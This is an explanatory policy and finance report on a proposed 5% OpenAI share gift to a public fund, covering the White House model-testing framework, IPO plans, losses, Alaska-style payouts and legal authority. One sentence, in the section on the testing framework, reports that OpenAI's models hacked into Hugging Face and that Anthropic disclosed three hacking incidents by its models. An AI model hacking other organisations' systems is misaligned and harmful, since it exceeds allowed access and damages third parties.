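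Trump's June order had already outlined the process. The government would develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the company and the government would choose together.

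The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a developer that followed every step could wait longer than 30 days to reach the public. For GPT-5.6, the partner stage alone lasted 13 days.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and officials met companies the next day to go through it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies had not seen the details before the meeting.

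The White House decided not to publish the framework, although only the tests and thresholds were classified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

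This secrecy makes it hard to judge how the framework has worked. On 1 September, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The split fits the framework's idea of trusted partners, but Anthropic had divided its June models the same way before the framework existed.

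A settled procedure should reduce what a company can gain from personal favour. In June, the launch of GPT-5.6 depended on conversations between Altman and a few senior officials. Under the framework, a developer can submit its model, wait for a limited time and deal mainly with technical staff. Over the summer, officials also gained reasons to be strict with every company. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic later disclosed three hacking incidents involving its own models.

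But officials kept considerable discretion. They decide which models the framework covers and help choose the trusted partners, and the Commerce Department can still threaten export controls against a company that declines to take part. Because the thresholds are secret, a company that waits longer than a rival cannot easily tell whether the cause was a more dangerous model or worse relations with the administration.

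## What did OpenAI stand to gain before a stock market listing?

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares on the stock market when the 5% proposal became public, and it needed investors who would accept several more years of heavy losses. Giving away 5% of the company would have cost its owners $42.6 billion on paper, but they would have gained overall if the gift had raised OpenAI's value by more than about 5.3%. Political goodwill was the most likely way for the gift to have that effect. A donated stake would not have obliged the government to rescue OpenAI, but some investors might have come to expect a rescue.

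### The listing slips to 2027

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. An S-1 describes a company's business, finances and risks. Dina reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026) that OpenAI worked with the banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and filed a week after Anthropic. The regulator comments on a confidential draft before the company publishes it, so outsiders still had to rely on leaks for most information about OpenAI's finances.

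OpenAI had not chosen a date for its listing. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned reports that it could come as early as September, but OpenAI warned that it might wait because some things are "easier as a private company". In early July, investors could still reasonably expect the listing within months.

That changed over the summer. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility on timing. Altman then ruled out a 2026 listing (The Information, *OpenAI's Next Round*). On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects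 to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). This was still the plan in early December.

Meanwhile OpenAI went back to private investors. In November it closed an $11 billion investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake was worth $62.5 billion. But OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By December it had lowered its target to $20 billion and was struggling to reach even that, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

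### Revenue, losses and rivals

The July story appeared just after OpenAI finished a very expensive quarter. The table shows its results for that quarter and the next, taken from *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that summarises Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal reporting.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
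| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding it gives the $13.5 billion loss reported in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

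OpenAI's annualised revenue, which extends recent sales to a full year, then stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The November figure was about 20% below the company's target, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the number. Investors had reason to be wary of it, because in October the company gave a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

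OpenAI was not about to run out of money. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and The Information reported that it expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. If the whole $130 billion were cash, it would last until late 2029 at that rate. Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, wrote that the company would not make a profit until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, so it had little room for delay.

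OpenAI had also promised to spend far more money than it had. By November 2025, it had committed $1.4 trillion to data centres and other infrastructure, about 70 times its annualised revenue at the time, according to Storyboard18. The spending would be spread over many years, but OpenAI could afford it only if its revenue grew enormously or outsiders kept supplying money.

Competitors made both harder. In the second quarter, Anthropic made a small operating profit and its revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time. In the third quarter, it took in about $17 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts all the sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. OpenAI responded with what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes as aggressive price cuts.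 By November, OpenAI was earning most of its revenue from businesses, the market where Anthropic was strongest. Google was also gaining customers with a new model called Neon.

Investors also no longer had to wait for OpenAI to list if they wanted to own part of a leading AI developer. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its IPO in November. In early December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their IPO price.

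### An investigation by 42 states

Four days after OpenAI announced its IPO filing, the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed the company for documents on behalf of a bipartisan coalition of 42 states. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that the states were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection. The subpoena also covered advertising, health data and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026).

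OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively", according to Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general over safety* (2026). Florida had sued the company and Altman earlier in June, accusing them of knowingly releasing an unsafe product. OpenAI responded that it had industry-leading protections.

These cases mattered for the IPO because a company must disclose serious legal risks to investors when it sells them shares. A federal stake would have done little to remove those risks, because state attorneys general enforce their own states' laws and the president cannot order them to stop. Public ownership might have made OpenAI a less popular target, but there is no evidence that the company offered the shares for this reason.

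### When the gift would pay for itself

After the gift, the existing owners would hold 95% of OpenAI. They would break even if 95% of its new value equalled 100% of its old value:

new value = old value ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053 × old value

At the March valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI's value would have to rise by about $45 billion, to about $897 billion, to offset the gift. This is slightly more than the $42.6 billion gift itself because the fund would also own 5% of the increase.

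The gift could also pay for itself by making a successful listing more likely. Suppose OpenAI would be worth $1,000 billion if its listing went well and $500 billion if it went badly, and that the chance of success was 70%. Its expected value would be $850 billion. To make up for giving away 5% of the company, the chance of success would have to rise to about 79%. That is a large increase to expect from political goodwill, but not an absurd one for a company whose product officials could take off the market.

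A change of 5.3% is small compared with the usual swings in AI valuations. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between March and November without any gift, while some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's IPO valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. So an owner could believe that the gift would pay off, but nobody could have confirmed it afterwards from the share price.

The calculation also depends on who supplies the shares. If the OpenAI Foundation alone gave up five percentage points of the 26% stake it held in October 2025, OpenAI's value would have to rise by about 24% for the foundation to break even. Microsoft and the other investors would give up no shares and would profit from any increase.

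Nolan suggested that giving shares away before the IPO would cost OpenAI relatively little. That is true of the shares' value on the day of the transfer, but the owners would also give up 5% of all later growth. The better reason to act early is that a private company has fewer shareholders to persuade. Rebecca Patterson, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said on a July podcast that she expected lawsuits if a share transfer hurt existing shareholders or lacked the board's approval (Patterson and Mallaby, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*).

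### Why OpenAI might have offered the shares

According to Axios, OpenAI says a stake would give the public a share of AI's gains. Altman's record supports this. In 2021, well before OpenAI was preparing to list, he proposed a share tax that would have cost the company more than 5%. But a wish to share the gains doesn't explain why OpenAI took the idea to the Trump administration. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, already owned about a quarter of the company and could have given some of that wealth to the public without waiting for the government or OpenAI's competitors.

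Investors who spoke to Axios were more cynical. They thought the offer read like a "PR stunt" to make it seem that the public could benefit from AI just as it threatened people's jobs. According to Patterson on the podcast, Jonathan Hillman, who tracks government shareholdings at the Council on Foreign Relations, had described a stake in OpenAI as closer to "political insurance" than industrial policy. None of them claimed to know what Altman intended, but the investors' view still deserves some weight because OpenAI's investors might have had to pay for much of the gift.

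The gift could have served OpenAI as insurance against government restrictions on its models. The two-week delay to the general release of GPT-5.6 cannot justify a $42.6 billion gift on its own, because even losing all revenue for those two weeks would have cost OpenAI only about $1 billion at its second-quarter rate. An order like the one that shut down Anthropic's newest models would have been much more serious, especially if it had lasted for months or arrived just before the IPO. Goodwill that made such an order less likely could have been worth more than 5.3% of the company. But that goodwill could expire with the administration, since a new president would owe OpenAI nothing for the gift, and OpenAI would not get the shares back.

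Mallaby thought Altman was trying to appeal to the people who would buy shares in the IPO. He expected them to see the stake as a sign that the government supported OpenAI and would help it win business, which would make the shares easier to sell. He pointed to the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a stake in 2025. Citing a New York Times story, he said that Lutnick had called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips.

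Patterson was initially sceptical because she thought OpenAI had plenty of access to capital. Mallaby replied that the company was in financial trouble and had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in March. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) listed $50 billion of that from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Large investors often pay in instalments or attach conditions, which might explain Mallaby's lower figure, but he gave no breakdown. The $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet in December suggests that much of the money arrived, unless the total includes a lot besides cash.

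OpenAI's trouble filling its autumn funding round makes Mallaby's theory more believable than it was in July. Still, the 5% proposal was a poor signal about OpenAI in particular. If Anthropic, Google and the others each gave 5%, they would all get the same endorsement, which wouldn't help investors choose between them. The signal could only have helped OpenAI against smaller companies outside the scheme, or made investors more confident in AI companies generally. It would have favoured OpenAI over its main rivals only if OpenAI gave shares and they refused.

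OpenAI may also have hoped to avoid a larger, compulsory stake by offering politicians a milder alternative to the 50% that Sanders and Bannon wanted. Altman had the idea before Sanders's bill, but the bill could explain why he kept promoting his idea in June and July.

If owners faced a 10% chance of losing half their shares, they could expect to lose 5% on average, the same as the gift. So even if the gift removed this threat completely, that alone would have justified it only if they put the chance above 10%. That seems high for a bill that would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. The gift would not have removed the threat completely, because Congress could still tax the companies later. It might even have made a larger stake easier to demand, since the companies would have accepted that the public should own part of them.

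Of the possible commercial motives, political goodwill fits the evidence best. OpenAI could have sought it while also acting on Altman's long-standing belief in public ownership.

### Would a stake have been a backstop?

A backstop is an open or implied promise that the government will support a company in financial trouble. Critics already suspected OpenAI of wanting one because of remarks Friar made at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025. She said OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support, according to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*. She also spoke of a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*).

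Friar was describing a guarantee on loans. If the government promises to repay a lender when the borrower can't, taxpayers take on risk that the lender would otherwise bear, so the lender charges less interest and will usually lend a larger part of the cost. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and lenders will normally cover 60% of it, leaving OpenAI or its partners to find $4 billion. If a guarantee persuades the lenders to cover 80%, that amount falls to $2 billion. If it also cuts the interest rate from 9% to 5%, the borrower saves $320 million a year on the $8 billion loan.

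Friar withdrew the remark that night. She wrote that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said she had meant that the government and private companies should build up American industrial capacity together. Altman wrote on X the next day that governments should not pick winners or losers and that he did not want the government to bail OpenAI out if it failed.

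This did not satisfy everyone in Congress. A letter to White House officials that month, published by the Senate Banking Committee, raised the possibility that OpenAI had "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the wider economy, so that the government would have to save it. When Altman's offer of shares became public eight months later, the offer was easy to see as part of such a strategy. Patterson asked Mallaby on the podcast whether the stake was a backstop. Mallaby preferred to call it a signal, but also said that government help in winning business would keep OpenAI afloat.

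A guarantee legally obliges the government to pay particular lenders if a borrower defaults, but owning donated shares would not. If OpenAI went bankrupt, the fund could lose the value of its shares, but OpenAI's lenders could not demand repayment from the fund or the Treasury. The 5% proposal, as reported, would therefore not have given OpenAI the cheaper loans Friar had described unless lenders believed the government would step in anyway.

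A public stake might have given politicians some reason to help OpenAI, since they would have to explain the public's losses if its share price collapsed. The pressure would probably be greatest if the shares were in children's Trump Accounts, where families could see the loss for themselves. Officials could help without a formal bailout by giving OpenAI federal contracts or encouraging other companies to buy from it.

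But a 5% stake would give the government little financial reason to rescue OpenAI. For every $1 billion that a rescue added to the value of OpenAI's shares, the fund would gain only $50 million. If the government spent tens of billions of dollars on saving the company, it would more likely be to protect banks, chipmakers, jobs or national security, and it would have those reasons without a stake. The government ended up owning about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, as Patterson recalled, but it got those shares by rescuing the companies, so protecting a stake was not its reason for the rescues.

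Some people expected AI companies to ask the government for help whether or not it owned part of them. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer urged policymakers to prepare to refuse such requests if the AI boom collapsed. A public stake could make refusing a little harder.

A rescue would also be worth less to buyers of OpenAI's shares than to its lenders. AIG's lenders benefited when the government kept the company going, but its previous shareholders were left with only about 8% of it. Shareholders would gain more from lenders expecting a rescue than from the rescue itself, because those lenders would charge OpenAI less interest.

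Congress could try to prevent that expectation by writing into law that the government owes the companies no support, but this might not be enough. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told investors for years that the government did not guarantee their debts. Investors still lent to them at low interest rates because they expected a rescue, and in 2008 the Treasury provided one.

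## How would the fund hold shares and pay Americans?

If the fund had held 5% of OpenAI at the March 2026 valuation, it could have paid each American about $5 a year. It would have had to sell shares to do so, because OpenAI was losing money and paid no dividends. The reports on the 5% proposal mention the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model but give no rules for holding or selling the shares or handing out the proceeds.

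### Getting 5% of a company

If OpenAI issued new shares to the fund, a short calculation gives the number needed. If a company has 100 shares and issues n more to the fund, the fund owns n shares out of 100 + n. For a 5% stake:

n ÷ (100 + n) = 0.05, so n = 5 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.26

Someone who owned 10 of the original 100 shares still has 10, but out of 105.26, so their holding falls from 10% to 9.5%.

Companies sometimes dilute their owners by about 5% in a single day. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), so buyers got about 5.4% of it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in return, whereas OpenAI would get no money from the fund.

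If the OpenAI Foundation gave the fund some of its own shares, an owner with 10% of OpenAI would still have 10%. The foundation is the obvious donor because it is a very wealthy charity. In June the Financial Times put its largely undisbursed funds at more than $200 billion, according to text reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Most of that must be OpenAI shares, since the foundation's 26% stake is worth about $222 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Giving the fund 5% of OpenAI would take almost a fifth of the foundation's shares. The gift would also be much bigger than any the foundation has planned. It has pledged at least $1 billion over the coming year and $25 billion in the long term, according to Mentat, a site that rates AI news.

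Later share sales would dilute the fund's stake, as they would any other owner's. OpenAI's $11 billion investment in November would have cut a 5% stake to about 4.96%. An IPO the size of Anthropic's would cut it to about 4.7%. The fund could avoid this only by buying more shares or negotiating a right to additional shares for free.

An agreement would also have to specify how to count the shares. ABC News valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion, based on the same closing price of about $97. The higher figure probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others but not yet issued. A 5% stake would be worth $87.5 billion on the higher count and $65 billion on the lower one.

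### Holding and selling the shares

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, told Nolan in June that it was still undecided what voting rights the fund would have, who would sit on its board and how an "AI dividend" would reach households. The fund might take a passive stake, with no seats on the companies' boards and no independent use of its votes. This wouldn't affect the payments to Americans, because a passive owner can still collect dividends and sell shares.

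The fund could not easily sell OpenAI shares before the company's IPO. OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If the fund then had to wait six months, as large shareholders often do, it could not sell shares on the stock market until the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

Patterson worried that if the government sold shares, other investors would see it as a bad sign and the price would fall, hurting both the company and the government's remaining stake. Hillman replied that a fund partly insulated from politics could occasionally sell some shares without alarming investors as much. He also thought officials were paying very little attention to how they would eventually sell the stakes they were acquiring.

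If a fund with 5% of OpenAI sold 4% of its shares each year, it would sell at most 0.2% of the company a year, which a large stock market could probably absorb. Selling the whole 5% at once would be much more disruptive. But even the smaller sales would leave the fund with about two thirds of its original shares after ten years, and the share price would have to rise by about 4.2% a year for the stake to keep its value.

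The alternative is to wait for dividends, which could take decades. Google went public in 2004 and was very profitable for most of the next two decades, but its parent company, Alphabet, paid its first dividend only in 2024. OpenAI is still years away from making a profit, and when it does, it might prefer to spend the money on more data centres.

### How the Alaska Permanent Fund works

Alaska's fund gets its money from royalties, which companies pay the state for the right to extract oil and other minerals. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put part of this income into a permanent fund. A state agency, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), manages the money. The state constitution requires the fund to receive at least 25% of mineral royalties, and a later law raised this to 50% for leases issued after 1979, according to APFC's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. In the year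 to June 2026, the fund received $535 million in royalties and earned 12.42% on its investments (APFC, 2026).

The fund has two accounts. The Principal holds the royalties, and the constitution allows the state to invest this money but not to spend it. The Earnings Reserve holds the profits the fund has collected, such as interest, rent, dividends and gains on investments it has sold. Legislators can spend the Earnings Reserve with a simple majority vote. At the end of June 2026 the fund was worth $91.9 billion, with $73.8 billion in the Principal and $18.1 billion in the Earnings Reserve.

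APFC invests both accounts together in a wide range of assets. In May 2024, a third of the fund was in stocks, according to APFC's *OUR PERFORMANCE*. Most of the rest was in bonds, private companies, property and infrastructure. The fund therefore depends much less on oil than the royalties paid into it do.

Each year the state can withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five years, leaving out the most recent year. For the financial year that began in July 2026, the limit was $4.0 billion, because the fund's value averaged $79.9 billion from 2021 to 2025. Using an average stops the withdrawal from rising and falling sharply with the markets.

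Legislators then divide the withdrawal between dividends for residents and public services. The dividend has varied a lot in recent years:

- In 2024 it was $1,702, which included a one-time energy payment of about $298, according to Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*.
- In 2025 it was $1,000, and the state paid it to more than 600,000 people, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025).
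- In 2026 it was $1,200, including $200 for energy, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

Politics explains much of this variation. The governor had proposed about $3,900 for 2025, but legislators approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The payments were expected to cost $685.3 million, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), less than a fifth of that year's $3.8 billion withdrawal. The newspaper found that since 2020 legislators had approved larger dividends in election years.

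Alaska's constitution protects the fund's savings but doesn't guarantee anyone a dividend. To protect the savings further, the fund's trustees have asked for a constitutional amendment that would merge its two accounts, so that legislators could no longer spend the whole Earnings Reserve with one vote (APFC). A national fund would face similar pressure from Congress, which has a large deficit to cover.

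### Where the comparison with Alaska fails

Oil companies pay Alaska in cash, which APFC can immediately invest in almost anything. An AI fund would receive shares in a few companies, some of them unprofitable, and would have to sell those shares before it could buy anything else or pay anyone. Mallaby pointed out that Alaska took six years to pay its first dividend, even with cash coming in from the start.

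Alaska's fund also receives royalties every year, even when its investments do badly. The 5% proposal, as reported, involved a single donation, so the AI fund would receive no replacement shares if it sold too early or the companies failed.

The largest difference is the number of people sharing the money. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so its fund holds about $124,000 for each of them. OpenAI's $42.6 billion would come to about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. A national fund would need about $42 trillion to match Alaska's per person, more than five times the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta.

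### How much each American would get

The fund could sell its whole OpenAI stake and pay everyone $125, but only once. If it instead paid out 4% of its value each year, slightly less than Alaska's limit, it could distribute $1.7 billion a year, or about $5 per person.

Matching stakes from the other leading AI companies would make the fund much larger. The table uses valuations from November 2026. OpenAI's comes from its funding that month, and Anthropic's is its value after its first day of trading on 19 November.

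The other two figures, for Alphabet and Meta, are estimates. Alphabet was probably worth about $3.6 trillion, because ABC News put the chipmaker Nvidia at that value on 19 November and Alphabet overtook it the next day, according to Al Bayan's *«إنفيديا» تتراجع إلى رابع أكبر شركة في العالم في القيمة السوقية* (2026). Inquisitr cited a BBC report that Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion, was worth nearly as much as Meta, which fits the $1.54 trillion that TickerLeague's *Top Companies by Market Cap* gave for Meta in May.

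| | Company value | 5% stake | Per person, paid once | Per person, 4% each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $257 | $10 |
| Alphabet | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | $529 | $21 |
| Meta | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $221 | $9 |
| All four | $8.1 trillion | $405 billion | $1,191 | $48 |
| All four, if values triple | $24.3 trillion | $1,215 billion | $3,574 | $143 |
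| All four, if values fall by 80% | $1.6 trillion | $81 billion | $238 | $10 |

Alphabet and Meta would supply almost two thirds of this fund, but would supply much less if they gave shares only in their AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would provide $150 billion, enough to pay each person about $18 a year.

Alphabet and Meta pay dividends, so the fund would have a little income without selling shares. If their dividends came to 0.5% of the companies' value each year, the fund would receive about $1.3 billion, or less than $4 per person.

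These amounts are too small to make up for lost wages. A yearly dividend of $1,000 for everyone, the amount Alaska paid in 2025, would cost $340 billion. At a 4% payout, the fund would need $8.5 trillion, slightly more than all four companies are worth together.

Including more companies would increase the payout, but Mallaby thought it would still be far too little to compensate someone whose career prospects AI had badly damaged. He imagined the government taking 5% of the 12 largest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, and dividing the shares among children only. Each child would get a one-time payout of a bit less than $20,000.

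The yearly payments would also be hard to keep steady. Alaska's formula could seriously deplete a fund that held only AI shares. Suppose the four-company fund had been worth $405 billion for several years and then lost 80% of its value. Because the formula ignores the most recent year, a 4% withdrawal would still be $16.2 billion, a fifth of the $81 billion left. The fund would need a more cautious rule, or a wider range of investments before it began paying out.

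### Dividends, Trump Accounts or personal shares

The administration could put the shares in a national fund, which Lutnick reportedly preferred, or in Trump Accounts, which Bessent reportedly preferred. It could also give shares directly to adults, as Altman suggested in 2021. The choice would determine who gets the money and when. The table compares the three options, based on a population of about 73 million children and 267 million adults. The OpenAI figures use the March valuation.

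| | National fund | Trump Accounts | Shares for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the shares | The fund | Each child | Each adult |
| From 5% of OpenAI | $5 per person each year | $580 per child, once | $160 per adult, once |
| From 5% of all four companies | $48 per person each year | $5,500 per child, once | $1,500 per adult, once |
| When people can spend it | As the fund pays out | From about age 18 | When they can sell |
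| Who is left out | Anyone the payout rules exclude | Adults, and children without accounts | Children and people born later |

A national fund could reach the most people, including those not yet born, if it kept enough of its assets. In its April paper, OpenAI promised a stake to "every citizen", which would exclude more than 20 million residents who are not citizens. But Congress could spend the returns on something else, as Alaska's legislators do with most of what they withdraw from their state's fund.

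Equal payments would also give workers who lost their jobs to AI no more than anyone else. Patterson asked whether a fund should pay every American or only those workers. If the OpenAI fund's $1.7 billion a year went to a million laid-off workers, each would get about $1,700 instead of $5, but officials would have to decide whether AI had caused each layoff.

Altman has mentioned Trump Accounts as a possible model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz. The accounts already exist, and the money in them belongs to the child, so a later Congress would find it harder to redirect. But children generally can't withdraw it until the year they turn 18. If a baby's $580 grew by 7% a year, it would be worth about $2,000 by then. The accounts can hold only index funds, so Congress would probably have to change the rules to use them this way.

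Adults would get nothing from this plan, even though they could lose their jobs in the next few years. Children whose parents never opened an account would also miss out, and they might well come from the poorest families. Anthropic has suggested investment accounts open to everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI, according to Axios. These would cover the workers whom Trump Accounts leave out.

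Giving adults their own shares would let them choose whether to sell, and might also give them votes. But it would be difficult before OpenAI's IPO. Under US securities law, a company generally has to publish regular financial reports once it has 2,000 registered shareholders, and this plan would create millions unless a custodian held the shares for them. Many adults would also need to open an investment account to receive a gift worth $160.

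People who needed cash would probably sell first and miss any later growth. Something similar happened in Russia in the early 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the wealth. A ban on early sales would reduce this risk, but the people who most needed the money could not use it.

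A one-time gift would also leave out everyone who turned 18 after it. Altman's 2021 plan avoided this problem because companies would have handed over new shares every year.

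## Does the plan need an act of Congress?

Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before a national fund could keep the companies' shares and pay Americans from the returns. Without a new law, officials could still accept the shares under certain conditions, and the OpenAI Foundation could put cash into children's Trump Accounts. Separately, the companies' directors can't simply give away property that belongs to shareholders.

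The White House had published no details of a plan for stakes in AI companies by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Whether the plan needs an act of Congress therefore depends partly on choices officials have not yet made.

### Accepting the shares

Federal officials generally need a law that allows them to accept a gift. Without this rule, agencies could raise their own funds and escape Congress's control over spending.

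One such law clearly covers shares, but using it would defeat the plan's purpose. Under *Accepting gifts*, a section of the U.S. Code, the Treasury secretary may accept "intangible personal property" only if the Treasury sells it and puts the proceeds toward the public debt. The Senate Finance Committee's *Authorizing of Acceptance by the Government of Gifts to Reduce the Public Debt* (1961) gave "stocks or securities" as examples of such property. OpenAI could therefore give the Treasury 5% of its shares without a new law, but the Treasury would have to sell them. The $42.6 billion would pay off about a thousandth of the national debt, and nobody would receive a dividend.

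Congress has also let particular agencies accept gifts for their own work, often for narrow purposes. An old list in *B-149711*, from Congress's audit office (GAO), includes gifts to the Merchant Marine Academy. The Treasury and Commerce secretaries have broader powers. Each may accept and hold property that helps the department do its work, with no duty to sell it.

These broader powers are probably the administration's best argument for taking the shares without Congress. But Congress has never given either department the job of paying every American a dividend from company shares. Commerce would also be accepting a gift worth billions of dollars from a company whose models it tests.

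The government's existing stakes don't settle whether the plan needs an act of Congress, because it acquired most of them by spending money or releasing grants. Lawyers disagree about whether that was legal. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) concluded that the Pentagon's purchases were probably unlawful. He noted that the White House budget office had asked Congress for explicit permission to buy stakes and had not received it, which suggests that officials doubted they already had the power. Peter Harrell, a lawyer and former White House official, has argued that the government has "colorable legal authority" to take stakes, meaning that the legal argument is at least plausible (quoted in LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*).

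OpenAI's donation would avoid part of this dispute because the government would spend nothing. Officials would still need permission to keep the shares and hand out the returns.

### Creating a fund to hold them

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 is the main obstacle to setting up a fund by presidential order. Under the Act, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. Congress passed the Act after finding that agencies were using corporations to do government business with little oversight.

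The Trump administration has itself read this rule strictly. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel applied it in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) to Natcast, a nonprofit that was due to receive up to $7.4 billion to run a national semiconductor centre. Private individuals had signed the papers to create Natcast in 2023, but the Commerce Department had chosen the committee that selected them and given them a 249-page guide with ready-made bylaws. The office concluded that Commerce had in effect created the corporation, and that no law specifically allowed it to.

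The lawyers wrote in the opinion that a general power to accept gifts does not include the power to create a corporation, so the gift laws for Treasury and Commerce would not be enough to create one for an AI fund. They also interpreted "acquire" to mean gaining ownership or legal control of a corporation. A 5% stake in OpenAI would fall well short of control, so the Act would probably allow the government to hold the shares but not to create a corporation to manage them.

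The Office of Legal Counsel's opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, but the office can change its position. In the Natcast opinion, it abandoned its earlier informal advice that the arrangement was legal. Changing position again for an AI fund would be awkward, because the office wrote the Natcast opinion for the Commerce Department, whose secretary reportedly prefers a fund.

The administration could try to avoid the Act by keeping the shares in an existing department, as it does with its Intel shares. This would require no new corporation, but the president's appointees would directly control the shares, without the separate board and payout rules that make Alaska's fund partly independent.

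Alternatively, the companies could create a private trust for the public. In 2000, the Office of Legal Counsel found no violation when private investors had set up a company without help from the agency that later made a deal with it. Officials could informally encourage such a trust, but choosing its trustees or writing its rules would risk the same problem as Natcast. The trust would be closer to a very large charity than to the national fund described in the July reports.

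Trump's February 2025 order doesn't solve these problems, because a president can order officials to use powers they already have but can't give them new ones or provide money that Congress has not approved. In the order, Trump asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to assess "any need for legislation" in their plan for a sovereign wealth fund. Hillman, who worked in the Commerce Department and two other agencies, told Patterson and Mallaby that the fund the Biden administration had considered would have required congressional action.

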